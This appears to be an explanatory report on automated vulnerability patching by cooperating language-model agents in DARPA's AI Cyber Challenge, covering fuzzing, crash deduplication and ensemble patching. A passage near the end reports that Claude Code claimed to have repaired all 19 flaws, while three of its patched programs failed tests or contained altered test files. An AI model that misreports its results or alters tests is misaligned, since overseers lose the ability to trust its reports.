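# Automated vulnerability patching by cooperating language models: how it works and what goes wrong when the patches are applied

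## What an automatic patch has to achieve

Automated vulnerability patching uses software to write and check fixes for security flaws with little or no help from a programmer. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private memory, crash a service or run their own code. A patch is a code change meant to remove the flaw. Many recent systems divide this work among several language models, with one diagnosing the flaw, another writing the patch and a third criticising it. Each model usually works as an agent, calling tools such as code search, an editor and a compiler in a loop.

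The work often begins with fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it misbehave. Most code does not directly accept the raw bytes a fuzzer produces, so someone has to write a harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. A C program that writes a few bytes past the end of an array will often keep running without any visible error, so fuzzing builds usually include a sanitizer, checking code inserted by the compiler that stops the program and reports such errors. An input that exposes a flaw is a triggering input, which the research literature calls a proof of vulnerability (PoV) or proof of concept (PoC).

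What counts as misbehaviour depends on the definition chosen. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that supplies much of the evidence on these systems, any input that crashed the target counted, according to a competitor's account in *AIxCC recap* (2025). Crashes included sanitizer reports for C and Java, timeouts and running out of memory. Such a definition excludes flaws that leak a password without causing a crash and flaws that no harness can reach.

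### Two conditions

A triggering input shows that something is wrong and gives a place where the program stopped. The root cause, the faulty code or assumption that made the failure possible, may lie a long way from there. Making the program survive that one input is therefore a much smaller job than repairing it. A correct patch has to meet two conditions:

1. No input may still trigger the flaw.
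2. Every legitimate input must give the intended result.

AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, under which a patch removes the vulnerability "while preserving the software's intended functionality". The most familiar way to fail the second condition is a regression, where something that worked before the patch no longer works. But the condition also covers intended functionality that did not work before the patch. If a legitimate input used to crash the program and a patch turns the crash into an error message, the patch has broken nothing that worked, but the user still does not get the intended result.

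A small example shows how the conditions come apart. A program receives messages over a network. The first byte of each message gives the length of the text that follows, anything from 0 to 255. One parsing routine reads this byte and passes the message to one of two handlers, for logins or for status updates. Both handlers call the same function to store the text:

```c
char buf[64] = {0};
memcpy(buf, text, length);   /* copies "length" bytes into buf */
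```

The program never compares the length with the size of the buffer. Suppose that the protocol allows texts of up to 64 bytes, and that the program has already checked that the message contains the number of bytes given by the length. A fuzzer generates a login message with a length of 200, the sanitizer stops the program at the copy, and a patching system receives only that input. The system might write any of these four patches.

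| Patch | Stops the reported crash | No input overflows the buffer | Legitimate messages work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject lengths above 64 where the length is read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reject lengths above 64 in the login handler only | Yes | No: a long status update still does | Yes |
| Delete the copy | Yes | Yes | No: the program loses every text |
| Reject lengths above 32 where the length is read | Yes | Yes | No: it refuses texts of 33 to 64 bytes |

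All four patches stop the reported crash, but only the first is correct. The patch to the login handler leaves an attacker a way in, because anyone who reads it learns about the missing check and can look for the other handler, which still lacks it. Deleting the copy removes the overflow, but the function no longer does its job. The limit of 32 is perhaps the hardest error to notice, because short messages still work and the new line looks like the kind of check that was missing.

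Even the first patch is correct only because of what the protocol allows. If the protocol permitted texts of 128 bytes, the check would reject legitimate messages, and the right fix would be a larger buffer. The crash report and the faulty line don't show which fix is right, so a person or a model has to find out what the program is supposed to do.

### Why passing the tests is not enough

Suppose the project has one functional test, which sends a 20-byte login message and expects the program to accept it. A system that runs this test and then replays the triggering input will approve all four patches. If the test also compares the stored text with the text sent, the patch that deletes the copy fails. A second test with a 40-byte text rules out the patch that sets the limit to 32, and a test with an over-long status update catches the patch that leaves a handler unguarded. These three checks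 would be enough, but each depends on someone thinking of the right input in advance, and the system was given only one of the inputs that overflow the buffer.

More tests narrow the gap but cannot close it, because both conditions are claims about every input and a test suite runs only a finite list. Even for this toy program, there are 2^512 different texts of exactly 64 bytes. One failing test is enough to refute either claim. Formal verification can in principle prove them, but it needs a precise specification of what the program should do, and few projects have one.

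A patch is *correct* if it meets both conditions, and *plausible* if it passes the automatic checks applied to it, whether or not it is correct. Because plausibility depends on the checks, an unchanged patch can stop being plausible when someone adds a test.

The organisers of APR-Comp, a competition for program-repair tools, make a similar distinction in their labels. They give each tool a public test suite and withhold a private one, which they generate from a version of the program they deem correct. A patch that passes the public tests but fails the private ones is labelled "over-fitting", meaning that it satisfies the tests the tool was given but not the program's purpose. The organisers also let competing teams submit tests against each other's patches, which makes the testing more rigorous than most patches ever face, though the number of tests is still finite.

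### From test suites to AIxCC

Over-fitting, where a patch passes the tests without correctly fixing the bug, is older than language models. GenProg, a repair tool from 2009, took a C program with at least one failing test, deleted statements or replaced them with others from the same program, and looked for a variant that passed the whole suite. Qi and colleagues later examined its output on a collection of real C bugs and judged that 104 of the 110 patches that passed the tests were over-fitting. Early repair tools were weak, so this rate is little guide to how current models perform. But an incorrect patch can still pass a test suite, whether a person or a program wrote it.

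The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) included automatic repair in its Cyber Grand Challenge, a security contest. In the final, on 4 August 2016, seven cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch vulnerabilities without human help, competed for eleven hours. They worked on compiled programs without source code, and their scores depended partly on whether patched programs stayed available. Team Atlanta, which later won AIxCC, notes in *ATLANTIS* (2025) that the programs were simplified binaries on a "contrived computer architecture".

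AIxCC (2023–2025), which DARPA ran with the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, moved the task to real open-source projects in C and Java and gave the teams access to commercial language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *SoK*. They had the organisers' database and every finalist's code, and they include organisers and members of several competing teams, including the winning team. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The scored round opened in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August.

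The systems faced 53 challenges, but only 48 counted because the other five had no harness. The 48 came from 24 code repositories, among them curl, Wireshark and the Java library PDFBox, and ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, a system received a recent change to the project and had to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. The organisers planted most of the flaws, modelling them on historical ones, so that a language model could not just recall a published fix. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025), every challenge was to come with fuzzing harnesses and many with functional tests. Trail of Bits is the security company whose system, Buttercup, finished second.

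AIxCC's published rules required a patch to apply to the source code, compile, and pass all available functional tests, possibly including tests that the organisers had written and that a system could not run itself. After the deadline, the organisers scored each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams and the organisers. A patch could not earn points by editing the harness or the tests. The rules also ruled out "unrealistic patches that hide an issue", such as fixing a double free (releasing the same memory twice) by removing every call that frees memory. Deleting the copy in the buffer example would also hide the issue in this way.

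Pooling the inputs was the most important change from the semifinal, where a team needed its own triggering input before it could earn points for a patch. Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC’s Finals with Buttercup* (2025) interprets the change as rewarding patches that repair root causes over those that filter out one particular input. Pooling also let teams test each other's patches, and *AIxCC curl details* (2025) describes competitors trying to find flaws in them to lower their rivals' scores. A patch that guarded only the login handler would have failed as soon as any team submitted a long status update. The pool was less effective at catching a limit of 32, because triggering inputs test only the first condition. Checking the second depended on the functional tests and on what reviewers noticed after the round.

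A successful patch earned between three and six points, depending on how quickly the system submitted it, against one or two for a triggering input. Wrong submissions lowered a team's total for the challenge only modestly. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. A team could lose more, up to seven points, if it had bundled a wrong patch with other findings about the same flaw. Even so, a maintainer who received two patches and found one of them wrong would probably value the pair at much less than 94% of its face value. The teams' accuracy varied widely and should be read with these incentives in mind.

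### What the final's totals measure

Competitors in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Earlier reports gave lower percentages. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the results slides by programme manager Carney, used a total of 70 planted flaws, which made the rates 77% and 61%. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* carried the same percentages. After a further review, DARPA corrected the total to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and left the number found at 54. Zhang and colleagues also count 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, and list them by project.

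One sentence in the corrected announcement is still easy to misread, because it describes the 68% as a share of the flaws "identified". The 68% is 43 out of all 63 flaws. As a share of the 54 that the systems found, 43 would be about 80%.

These totals are for the whole field. A flaw counts as patched if any of the seven systems patched it, so a project that installs one of them should not expect a rate of 68%. The flaws were also not especially hard. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer, with no language model, on the harnesses that could reach the planted flaws, it found 34 of the 63. They conclude that the final rewarded reliable coverage of many real projects more than solving very difficult problems. Several systems lost points because disks filled up or schedulers crashed. A patch counted only if it withstood the tests, the pooled inputs and the review after the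 round. This is much stronger evidence than replaying one crash, but it does not prove that both conditions hold.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA reported 18 of these in August 2025, with 11 patches. According to Carney, six of the flaws were in C and twelve in Java, and all 11 patches were for Java flaws. Three of those patches were written without an input that triggered the flaw. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws in ten projects in the competition database, of which the systems patched 12. The systems therefore patched about 61% of the unplanted flaws they found by DARPA's count, or 48% by Zhang's, compared with 80% of the planted flaws they found. The numbers are small, but these flaws most resemble the ones a maintainer would want fixed.

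## From a fuzzer's crash to a repair task

The AIxCC systems worked on top of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, which supplies the harnesses, build scripts and sanitizer settings for each project. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchIsland* that a patching system had to fit into this continuous process. Fuzzing doesn't stop at the first crash, so the system receives a stream of crashes, many of them repeats, and has to turn them into separate repair tasks. Each step can lose a flaw or mislead the patcher about it.

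### Coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer starts from sample inputs, called seeds, and makes small random changes to them, such as flipping bits or copying a block from one seed into another. Instrumentation in the program records which branches each input reaches. When a changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer adds it to the seeds, so over many runs the seeds reach deeper into the program.

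Good starting seeds save a lot of time. According to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta collected seeds from more than 400 open-source projects and sorted them into 90 categories, such as SQL queries and HTML documents. During the contest, a model read each harness and picked the matching categories. The team ran several fuzzers side by side on C programs and let them share seeds. When a challenge concerned a recent change, the system also compiled each harness with and without the change, using aggressive optimisation. If the two binaries were identical, the harness could not reach the changed code, and the system stopped fuzzing that harness.

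Every combination of harness and sanitizer is a separate program to fuzz. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes the fourth-place AIxCC system FuzzingBrain, gives the example of dropbear, an SSH server whose 17 harnesses, each compiled with three sanitizers, produce more than 50 programs. Dropping a sanitizer to save time is risky because each one detects different errors. With the wrong sanitizer, an input can trigger a flaw without anything reporting it, and the patcher never gets a task. AddressSanitizer, for instance, reports reads and writes outside a buffer but not signed integer overflow, where a calculation exceeds the largest value its type can hold. One planted flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an overflow of this kind, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer was needed to detect it. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but Zhang and colleagues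 found that only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly.

### Getting past format checks

Random changes usually make an input invalid if its format is strict. For example, if a program decompresses its input before parsing it, changing one byte of the compressed data will usually make decompression fail, so the fuzzer rarely tests the parser. A short script can avoid this by building the malformed data first and then compressing it.

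Six of the seven finalists had language models write seeds. A model might read the harness to learn the expected format, or study a branch that the fuzzer couldn't get past. The teams mostly asked the models for a Python script that produces the input. Team Atlanta and Shellphish also had models write grammars for input formats, which a fuzzer can use to generate many well-formed files. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup adds model-written test cases to libFuzzer and Jazzer, the standard fuzzers for C and Java in the contest. Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19.

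### Starting from suspect code

Five teams used models to look for code that seemed vulnerable, usually alongside static analysis, which examines a program without running it. The models proposed many false candidates, so the teams filtered them. Theori measured confidence by the probabilities its model assigned to its own answers, while Shellphish and Lacrosse combined weighted votes from several sources.

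FuzzingBrain uses language models to create inputs that trigger suspected flaws. For a recent change, it gives a model the change, the harness source and advice on the errors that the sanitizer detects. The model writes a script that creates an input file, and the system runs the harness on that file. If nothing crashes, the model gets the output and a list of the functions and branches that the input reached, with a few lines of source around each branch. By default, the system switches to another model after five failed attempts. For a whole codebase, static analysis first lists the functions that the harness can reach, and models then rank them by how likely they are to contain a flaw.

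A wrong guess does little harm at this stage, because running the harness shows whether the input causes a crash. Failed inputs are still useful because they often come close to causing one. FuzzingBrain keeps them for ten minutes in a folder it shares with an ordinary fuzzer, which can use them as seeds. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish also passed inputs in the other direction. When a fuzzer's input reached suspect code without crashing it, a separate agent tried to turn that input into one that did.

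### What plain fuzzing found

Zhang and colleagues ran a plain parallel fuzzer for comparison. It did much better in C than in Java, and the competing systems found most of the Java flaws it missed.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain parallel fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found only by the competing systems | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

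The fuzzer had 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours per run, and a flaw counted as found if any of three runs found it. It also had an advantage over the contestants because it ran only on harnesses known to reach a flaw. Still, longer runs or better seeds might have found more flaws.

The rate in C is high partly because the organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd easy to find, so that they could test patching and the grouping of duplicates. Java was harder for the fuzzer because its inputs had more complicated rules, its default seeds were poorer, and many of its flaws caused timeouts or exhausted memory instead of a clean crash.

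Of the 22 flaws that only the competing systems found, 15 were in challenges that came with a recent code change, which narrowed the search. Others required input that was URL-encoded, compressed or in a structured format such as PDF, which a model could write after reading the source code. Zhang and colleagues credit these finds mostly to the language models. Three teams that added models to fairly basic fuzzing each found several of these flaws, while the two teams that steered their fuzzers towards chosen code found no extra flaws in recent changes. This is reasonable evidence, but nobody reran the systems with the models switched off.

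The models struggled when an input needed several exact transformations in a row. Neither approach found a planted flaw in curl that required an input encrypted with AES and encoded in Base64. The systems found 54 flaws in total, so they must also have missed two of the 34 easy ones that plain fuzzing could find.

### Reproducing the crash

Before generating a patch, a system reruns the input to check that the crash is real. Team Atlanta did this in a copy of the organisers' environment and used the program's exit code to distinguish sanitizer errors, timeouts and memory exhaustion. When the task concerned a recent change to the code, it also ran the input on the version before the change and rejected the input if that version crashed too. This made sense in a contest that gave no points for older flaws, but a maintainer would usually want to know about them.

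Running an input once may not reproduce a crash. One planted flaw in systemd caused a crash only on the second execution, because the first left the program in a state that the second needed. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it once and discarded a valid finding. Testing a patch with a single run would also make a useless patch appear to work, because the program doesn't crash on the first run even if the flaw is still there.

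Reproduction shows that the failure is real, but the project's maintainers may still not treat it as a vulnerability. They reject some findings as outside their threat model.

### Grouping duplicate crashes

A fuzzer can produce hundreds of inputs for one flaw. Team Atlanta's incomplete logs from the final contain 1,003 triggering inputs, of which 118 passed the contest's automatic verification and 151 were duplicates. Team Atlanta's system submitted 47 patches. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single planted flaw. It identified duplicates by hashing the input file, which catches only exact copies, so an input that differs by one irrelevant byte is treated as new.

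Most systems compared the crashes themselves, often using the stack trace, the list of function calls active when the program stopped. The result depends on how much of the trace has to match. In the message program from the previous section, one missing length check lets both login messages and status updates overflow the same buffer. In shadowsocks, the organisers planted five separate overflows in one large function that parses JSON, and the crashes differed only in line number.

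| Crashes count as duplicates if they share | Message program: one missing check | shadowsocks: five overflows |
|---|---|---|
| The whole stack trace, with line numbers | Two tasks | Five tasks |
| The crashing line | One task | Five tasks |
| The crashing function | One task | One task |

Several systems grouped crashes by function or another coarse measure, so they failed to recognise the five shadowsocks overflows as separate flaws. Grouping by crashing line works in both examples, but it isn't reliable either. Two unrelated callers can pass bad lengths to the same copying routine and crash on the same line. A single flaw that corrupts a pointer can cause crashes on different lines, depending on where the program next uses that pointer.

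FuzzingBrain tried to correct for this with a second step. If two crashes differed in file or line, it showed both crash reports to three language models and treated the crashes as duplicates if at least two models classified them that way. The vote can merge crashes that the first step kept apart, but it can't separate distinct flaws that cause crashes on the same line.

Splitting a flaw into several tasks wastes effort and can produce competing patches. In the message program, one patcher might add a check to the login handler while another adds one to the status handler, and neither would fix the shared parsing routine. Team Atlanta allowed only ten patch requests for each combination of harness and sanitizer, so repeats of one flaw could use up the requests available for another. Zhang and colleagues suspect that poor grouping contributed to bursts of invalid patches from Theori and FuzzingBrain.

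Merging does more damage when it hides a flaw completely, but it can also discard useful evidence about a correctly grouped flaw. If the system keeps only the login message, it loses the status update that would show that a patch to the login handler is incomplete. Buttercup therefore gave its diagnosing agent up to 15 inputs per flaw, and Theori's system gave its agent up to three.

Whether two crashes have the same cause is often clear only after someone has written a fix. Four systems therefore checked which inputs each patch stopped and looked for a small set of patches that together stopped them all. This works well if the patches are correct. But a crash-suppressing patch, which stops the crash without fixing the root cause, can also stop inputs that trigger several different flaws, making them look like one.

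### What the patcher receives

All seven systems gave the patching model the crash or sanitizer report and feedback from failed attempts, and let it search the code. The teams could also check patches against the project's tests, though one team skipped them. Four systems added reports from static analysis, and four let the model inspect a running program with a debugger or coverage tool. Only three gave the model the bytes of the triggering input. In the message program, a model with those bytes would see immediately that the first byte, the length, was 200.

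The stack trace is usually the most specific clue in the package, but it shows where the program failed, which is not necessarily where the fix belongs. In the message program, the trace would list the copying function at the top, then the handler and the parsing routine. All three are plausible places for a fix, and the trace doesn't show which one should have checked the length. If the program had stored the bad length and used it later, the parsing routine might not appear in the trace at all.

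The trace can even point to the wrong file. The web server library Mongoose combines its source files into one large file before compiling. The combined file contains #line directives, which make the compiler attribute each line to its original file, so the sanitizer reports the original file's name. When Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on three planted flaws in Mongoose, the agents edited the files named in the report and missed the combined one.

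Timeouts give the patcher even less information. The trace shows only what the program was doing when time ran out, which could be any step of an endless loop or a harmless function the loop calls. Different timeouts also tend to look alike. One harness for PDFBox could reach four planted timeouts and two cases of memory exhaustion, and grouping merged distinct timeouts into one. The easiest timeout to reach kept interrupting the fuzzer before it could get to the deeper flaws. A temporary patch for that timeout might have let the fuzzer continue, but no team tried this.

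An agent can have the input that triggers a flaw and still fail to repair it. The two agents that Zhang and colleagues tested received the organisers' own inputs, but there were seven Java flaws that neither they nor any competing system could repair, four of which were infinite loops.

If the crash began with a recent change, the package can include that change, which narrows the search but can mislead the model. One FuzzingBrain strategy considers only the functions in the change and treats them all as vulnerable, so it will edit the wrong code if the change exposed an older flaw. Another strategy asks the model to consider functions that don't appear in the trace. Some strategies also include the conversation in which a model built the triggering input. The patcher then learns how the crash works but may also pick up a mistaken theory about its cause.

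### Patching without a triggering input

Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also patched suspected flaws that they couldn't trigger. Some flaws are easy to see in the source but hard to reach, for example when an attacker's data must first pass through several layers of encoding. The final also awarded points for such patches if they worked.

A system that patches suspected bugs may change code that was never faulty, so all three teams limited the number of these patches and submitted them late. Theori waited at least 45 minutes and also required that its patches based on real inputs had a record of success. Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed without a triggering input and allowed at most three such patches per task.

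For a recent change, FuzzingBrain gave the patching model every function that the change had modified. For a whole codebase, it had a model score the reachable functions from 1 to 10 and kept up to five that scored at least 7. In both cases, it assumed that the task contained one vulnerability. When it passed on the scored functions, it also told the patching model that the flaw was among them. Some changes in the final had no planted flaw, so a model could be told to repair code that had nothing wrong with it.

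FuzzingBrain's check on these patches was weak. Sheng and colleagues describe 60 seconds of fuzzing on the patched program, while Zhang and colleagues found 25 seconds in the submitted code. The system rejected a patch if this fuzzing produced a new crash. But it only tried this method after its fuzzers had failed to crash the original program for half the contest window, so another minute without a crash is almost no evidence that the patch removed the suspected flaw. At best, it shows that the patch didn't introduce a new, easily found crash.

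Team Atlanta required a triggering input for each patch because it wanted the patches to be precise. There is little evidence on how well the riskier approach of patching without one worked. The contest let teams pair a patch with a static-analysis report instead of a triggering input, but they submitted only three such pairs, and one was correct.

In shadowsocks, the most encouraging case, three systems fixed overflows without having inputs that triggered them, although two of the three could patch only when they had an input to start from. An input for one overflow led them to examine the function, and they fixed the same mistake wherever else it occurred.

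## How several models divide the work of writing a patch

A model's first patch often fails. The model may not have seen a type definition, the project may not compile, or the crash may still occur. Most patching systems therefore work in a loop that starts with a reproduced crash and ends when a patch passes the checks or the budget runs out.

1. Replay the crash against earlier patches, and skip it if one of them already stops it.
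2. Diagnose the flaw from the crash report and the source code.
3. Retrieve the functions, type definitions and callers that matter for the fix.
4. Write the patch.
5. Build the patched program, replay the triggering input and run the project's tests.
6. If a check fails, reflect on the cause and return to step 2, 3 or 4.
7. If the patch passes, check whether another patch has fixed the same flaw in the meantime.
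8. Submit the patch.

Patching systems differ in what chooses the next step (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*). In a fixed workflow, ordinary program code runs the steps in a set order. After a failure, it adds the failed patch and the error logs to the prompt and starts again. A single agent chooses each step, so after a failed build it might look up another function or undo its last edit. A multi-agent system divides the steps among separate agents.

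A unified diff, the standard format for a code change, requires exact line positions, which models often get wrong. So many systems ask the model for something simpler, such as a whole rewritten function or an old snippet with its replacement, and compute the diff themselves. RoboDuck, Theori's entry in AIxCC, records every edit in a virtual copy of the files, so it can undo one edit and keep the others.

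### Specialists working on one patch

One way to use several models is to give each a different part of the job. Xu and colleagues built such a system for their comparison. They cite Buttercup, which has a separate agent for diagnosis, as one of the systems in which dividing the work improved the patches.

For the message program from the first section, a retrieval agent would use the function names in the stack trace to fetch the copying function, the login handler and perhaps the parsing routine that calls it. A root-cause agent would read these and write a diagnosis, for example that nothing compares the length with the buffer size. A strategy agent would turn the diagnosis into a plan, a patch agent would turn the plan into code, and a validation agent would build and test the result. If a test failed, a reflection agent would read the errors and decide which agent should try again.

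The agents share a record of the diagnosis, the plan, the code snippets and the failed patches. The retrieval agent adds only the useful snippets to this record, not its intermediate searches, because long prompts cost more and can distract a model from the relevant code.

Team Atlanta built its agent Prism because of two problems with an earlier agent, according to *ATLANTIS*. The earlier agent sometimes filled its context window (the limit on how much text a model can process at once) before it found a valid patch, and its instructions covered too many jobs. Prism splits the work among three teams of two agents each. In the analysis team, one agent explores the code and keeps a notebook of snippets, and the other writes a strategy for the fix. In the patch team, one agent writes the change and the other reviews it. The evaluation team runs the tests and reports any failures.

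The patch team receives the strategy and the chosen snippets but not the notebook. This keeps its prompt short, but a fact the analysis team leaves out of the strategy and snippets is unlikely to reach the patch.

### Independent patchers

An ensemble gives the same flaw to several complete patchers and needs only one of them to succeed. Team Atlanta tried to build a single agent that could handle every kind of flaw, but each new case made it more complicated and more fragile. In the AIxCC final, the team's system, Atlantis, instead ran eight different agents. *PatchIsland* describes the patching part of Atlantis as a standalone system.

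| Agent | How it works | Models |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRetrieval | One agent alternates between searching the code and patching it | Claude 3.7 Sonnet or o4-mini |
| Prism | Three teams analyse, patch and evaluate | o4-mini |
| Vincent | Diagnoses the flaw, infers rules that the program should obey, then patches | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Martian | Finds the faulty function, then edits it | o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 |
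| ClaudeLike | A main agent sends read-only helpers to search the code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Eraser | A specially trained small model chooses which code to retrieve | Custom model |
| Aider, SWE-agent | Open-source coding agents | General commercial models |

Two of the agents ran with two models each, which made ten patchers in all. A main node sent each flaw to four sub nodes at once, and each sub node tried its agents one after another until one produced a patch that passed. The team put agents that used the same company's models on the same sub node, because running them one at a time made them less likely to exceed that company's usage limits.

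A system can discard many bad patches by building and testing each one, and Atlantis submitted the first patch that passed. It could not simply take a vote on the patches because, as Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* points out, two patches can do the same thing and look quite different as text.

An ensemble can also keep working when one patcher breaks. During the final, a code-analysis server that Martian depended on failed to start, and MultiRetrieval hit usage limits, but other agents still produced patches. But the agents shared a coordinator, which stopped when it encountered a broken symbolic link (one that points to a missing file) in systemd, so no agent could start and three systemd flaws went unpatched.

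### Writers and critics

In a third arrangement, one model judges patches written by another. Prism's reviewing agent checks each patch for syntax errors and nonsensical changes before the tests run, so that fewer unworkable patches reach the slow build step. If several models each produce a patch that passes the tests, another model can also compare the patches and choose among them.

Team Atlanta considered using a model as a judge in the final but decided against it because the contest awarded more points for early patches, and the system would have had to wait for several patchers, some of which might never finish. The team's later experiments, described below, suggest that a judge would have improved the patches.

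### One flaw's path through Atlantis

While testing its agents, Team Atlanta came across a double free in nginx, a widely used web server. An HTTP request can include a header called Prefer, which this version of nginx allows only once. When nginx reads the first Prefer header, it stores a pointer to it. Any further Prefer header reaches this code:

```c
if (r->headers_in.prefer) {
    ngx_log_error(/* ... */);
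    ngx_free(r->headers_in.prefer);
    return NGX_OK;
}
```

The second header makes nginx free the stored memory, but the pointer still holds the old address. The third header makes nginx free the same memory again, and the sanitizer stops the program. In Atlantis, a crash like this goes through the following steps:

1. The main node receives the project's name, the harness, the sanitizer and the request with three Prefer headers. It replays the request against earlier patches. If none of them stops the crash, it passes the task to the sub nodes.
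2. Suppose that Vincent is the first agent to produce a patch. It reads the sanitizer report and the bytes of the request, which it receives if there are fewer than 25,000, and searches the code until it can name a root cause. Here that would be the pointer left behind after the first free.
3. Vincent then infers properties, rules in plain English that this program should obey. One of them covers how nginx should respond to an invalid header.
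4. With the diagnosis and the properties in its prompt, the model names a file, the lines to replace and the new code. Vincent builds and tests the result and returns any errors to the model for another attempt.
5. The main node rebuilds the patched program with the organisers' own scripts and replays the request. It also confirms that the patch leaves the harness alone and changes only source code. If no other patch has fixed the flaw by then, it submits this one.

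Vincent infers properties because the team's agents kept patching this nginx flaw by setting the pointer to null after the free and changing nothing else. That stops the double free, but nginx then treats the third header as if it were the first and continues processing a request it should reject. The intended patch also ends the request with a "bad request" error and returns an error code.

The properties that *ATLANTIS* lists for this flaw don't clearly rule out the incomplete patches. One requires nginx either to reject the request and return an error, or to log the problem and return `NGX_OK`. A patch that only clears the pointer satisfies this rule as written, because the existing code already logs the problem and returns `NGX_OK`, although the report says the incomplete patches overlooked the rule. Another property is that nginx should keep exactly one copy of every single-value header.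 If Prefer is such a header, the incomplete patch violates this property, because a second Prefer header leaves nothing stored. The report doesn't show a patch that Vincent wrote from these properties, so the case explains why the team added the step but doesn't show that it works.

### Comparing one agent with several

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of these designs, giving four of them the same 19 Java flaws from AIxCC, drawn from six projects. For each flaw, every system received the triggering input, the harness, the tests and the code change that had introduced the flaw. The fixed workflow was FuzzingBrain, which some of the same researchers had built. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, represented systems not designed for security work. The token figures below are averages over the eight flaws that the first three designs all repaired with GPT-5.

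| Design | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tokens per flaw, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 8,000 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 | 21,000 |
| Multi-agent | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 | 159,000 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 of 19 | Not tested |

The multi-agent system repaired one more flaw than the single agent with GPT-5 but five fewer with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 19 flaws and one reported result for each combination, a difference of one or two means very little. The difference in resource use is much clearer. The multi-agent system called its agents only five to eight times in total for each easy flaw, but 42, 42 and 60 times for the three hardest flaws it repaired with GPT-5.

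The multi-agent system made the 60 calls while repairing an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a service for coordinating servers. The faulty code counted the colons in a server address but started each search from the beginning, so it kept finding the same colon. The fix was to continue each search from the previous colon. With GPT-5, the multi-agent system used about 586,000 tokens to repair this flaw, the single agent about 9,300 and the fixed workflow about 2,900.

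Claude Code repaired the most flaws but used many tokens, about 213,000 on average for the 15 repairs with published figures. It could write and run its own search scripts, while the purpose-built agents had a fixed set of tools. It reported repairing all 19 flaws, but when the researchers ran the tests themselves, three of the patched programs failed or contained altered test files. One failure was the ZooKeeper loop, where Claude Code stopped before testing its patch on every input that triggered the flaw.

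For all four designs, a patch counted as a repair if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. The researchers call such patches correct, but they don't report reviewing them by hand, so in this report's terms they are plausible patches.

These results support using an ensemble more than they support using a team of specialists. With GPT-5, the fixed workflow, the single agent and the multi-agent system repaired 12, 12 and 13 of the 19 flaws, respectively. At least one of them repaired 17, one more than Claude Code. Some of that gain may be luck, because models give different answers from run to run. Three attempts by the same system would probably also have repaired more flaws than one.

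### Different patchers or repeated attempts

*PatchIsland* reports a test that separates these two explanations. The full ensemble repaired 84 of 92 flaws from the AIxCC final data. Kim, Min and colleagues also gave five of its agents five attempts each at every flaw, and counted the flaw as repaired if any attempt worked. Prism and MultiRetrieval each repaired 84, Vincent 83, Martian 76 and ClaudeLike 72. Together, the five agents' 25 attempts per flaw repaired 87.

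Five attempts by one good agent therefore did as well as the ensemble, and adding four other designs repaired three more flaws. Different designs seem to help, but in this test running a good agent again could provide most of the benefit. *Prism* (2026) reports a lower figure for that agent, 77 of 92 AIxCC flaws, perhaps because it had fewer attempts. Prism repaired 13 of the 21 flaws whose fix lay outside the functions in the stack trace. Based on the percentages given, the best competing system repaired about eight of those, which is some evidence that a separate analysis team helps when the crash report points to the wrong place.

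All of the PatchIsland figures again count plausible patches, so 84 is an upper limit on the number of correct repairs. In the contest, the organisers accepted 31 of the 42 patches from this system that had passed its automatic checks. The comparison with rival systems is hard to use because the paper's text and table disagree about which of RoboDuck and Buttercup repaired 57 flaws and which repaired 16. The researchers also tested each rival's patcher outside the larger system it was built for, which may have caused some of its failures.

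*ATLANTIS* reports a smaller test on 22 flaws in C programs. The team assembled it after finishing the agents, so nobody could have tuned them to it. MultiRetrieval repaired 20 of the flaws, Martian and ClaudeLike repaired one of the remaining two, and Aider repaired the other. Aider was the simplest agent in the ensemble and made no repeated attempts. Together the agents repaired all 22, though a second run of MultiRetrieval might have repaired one of the two it missed.

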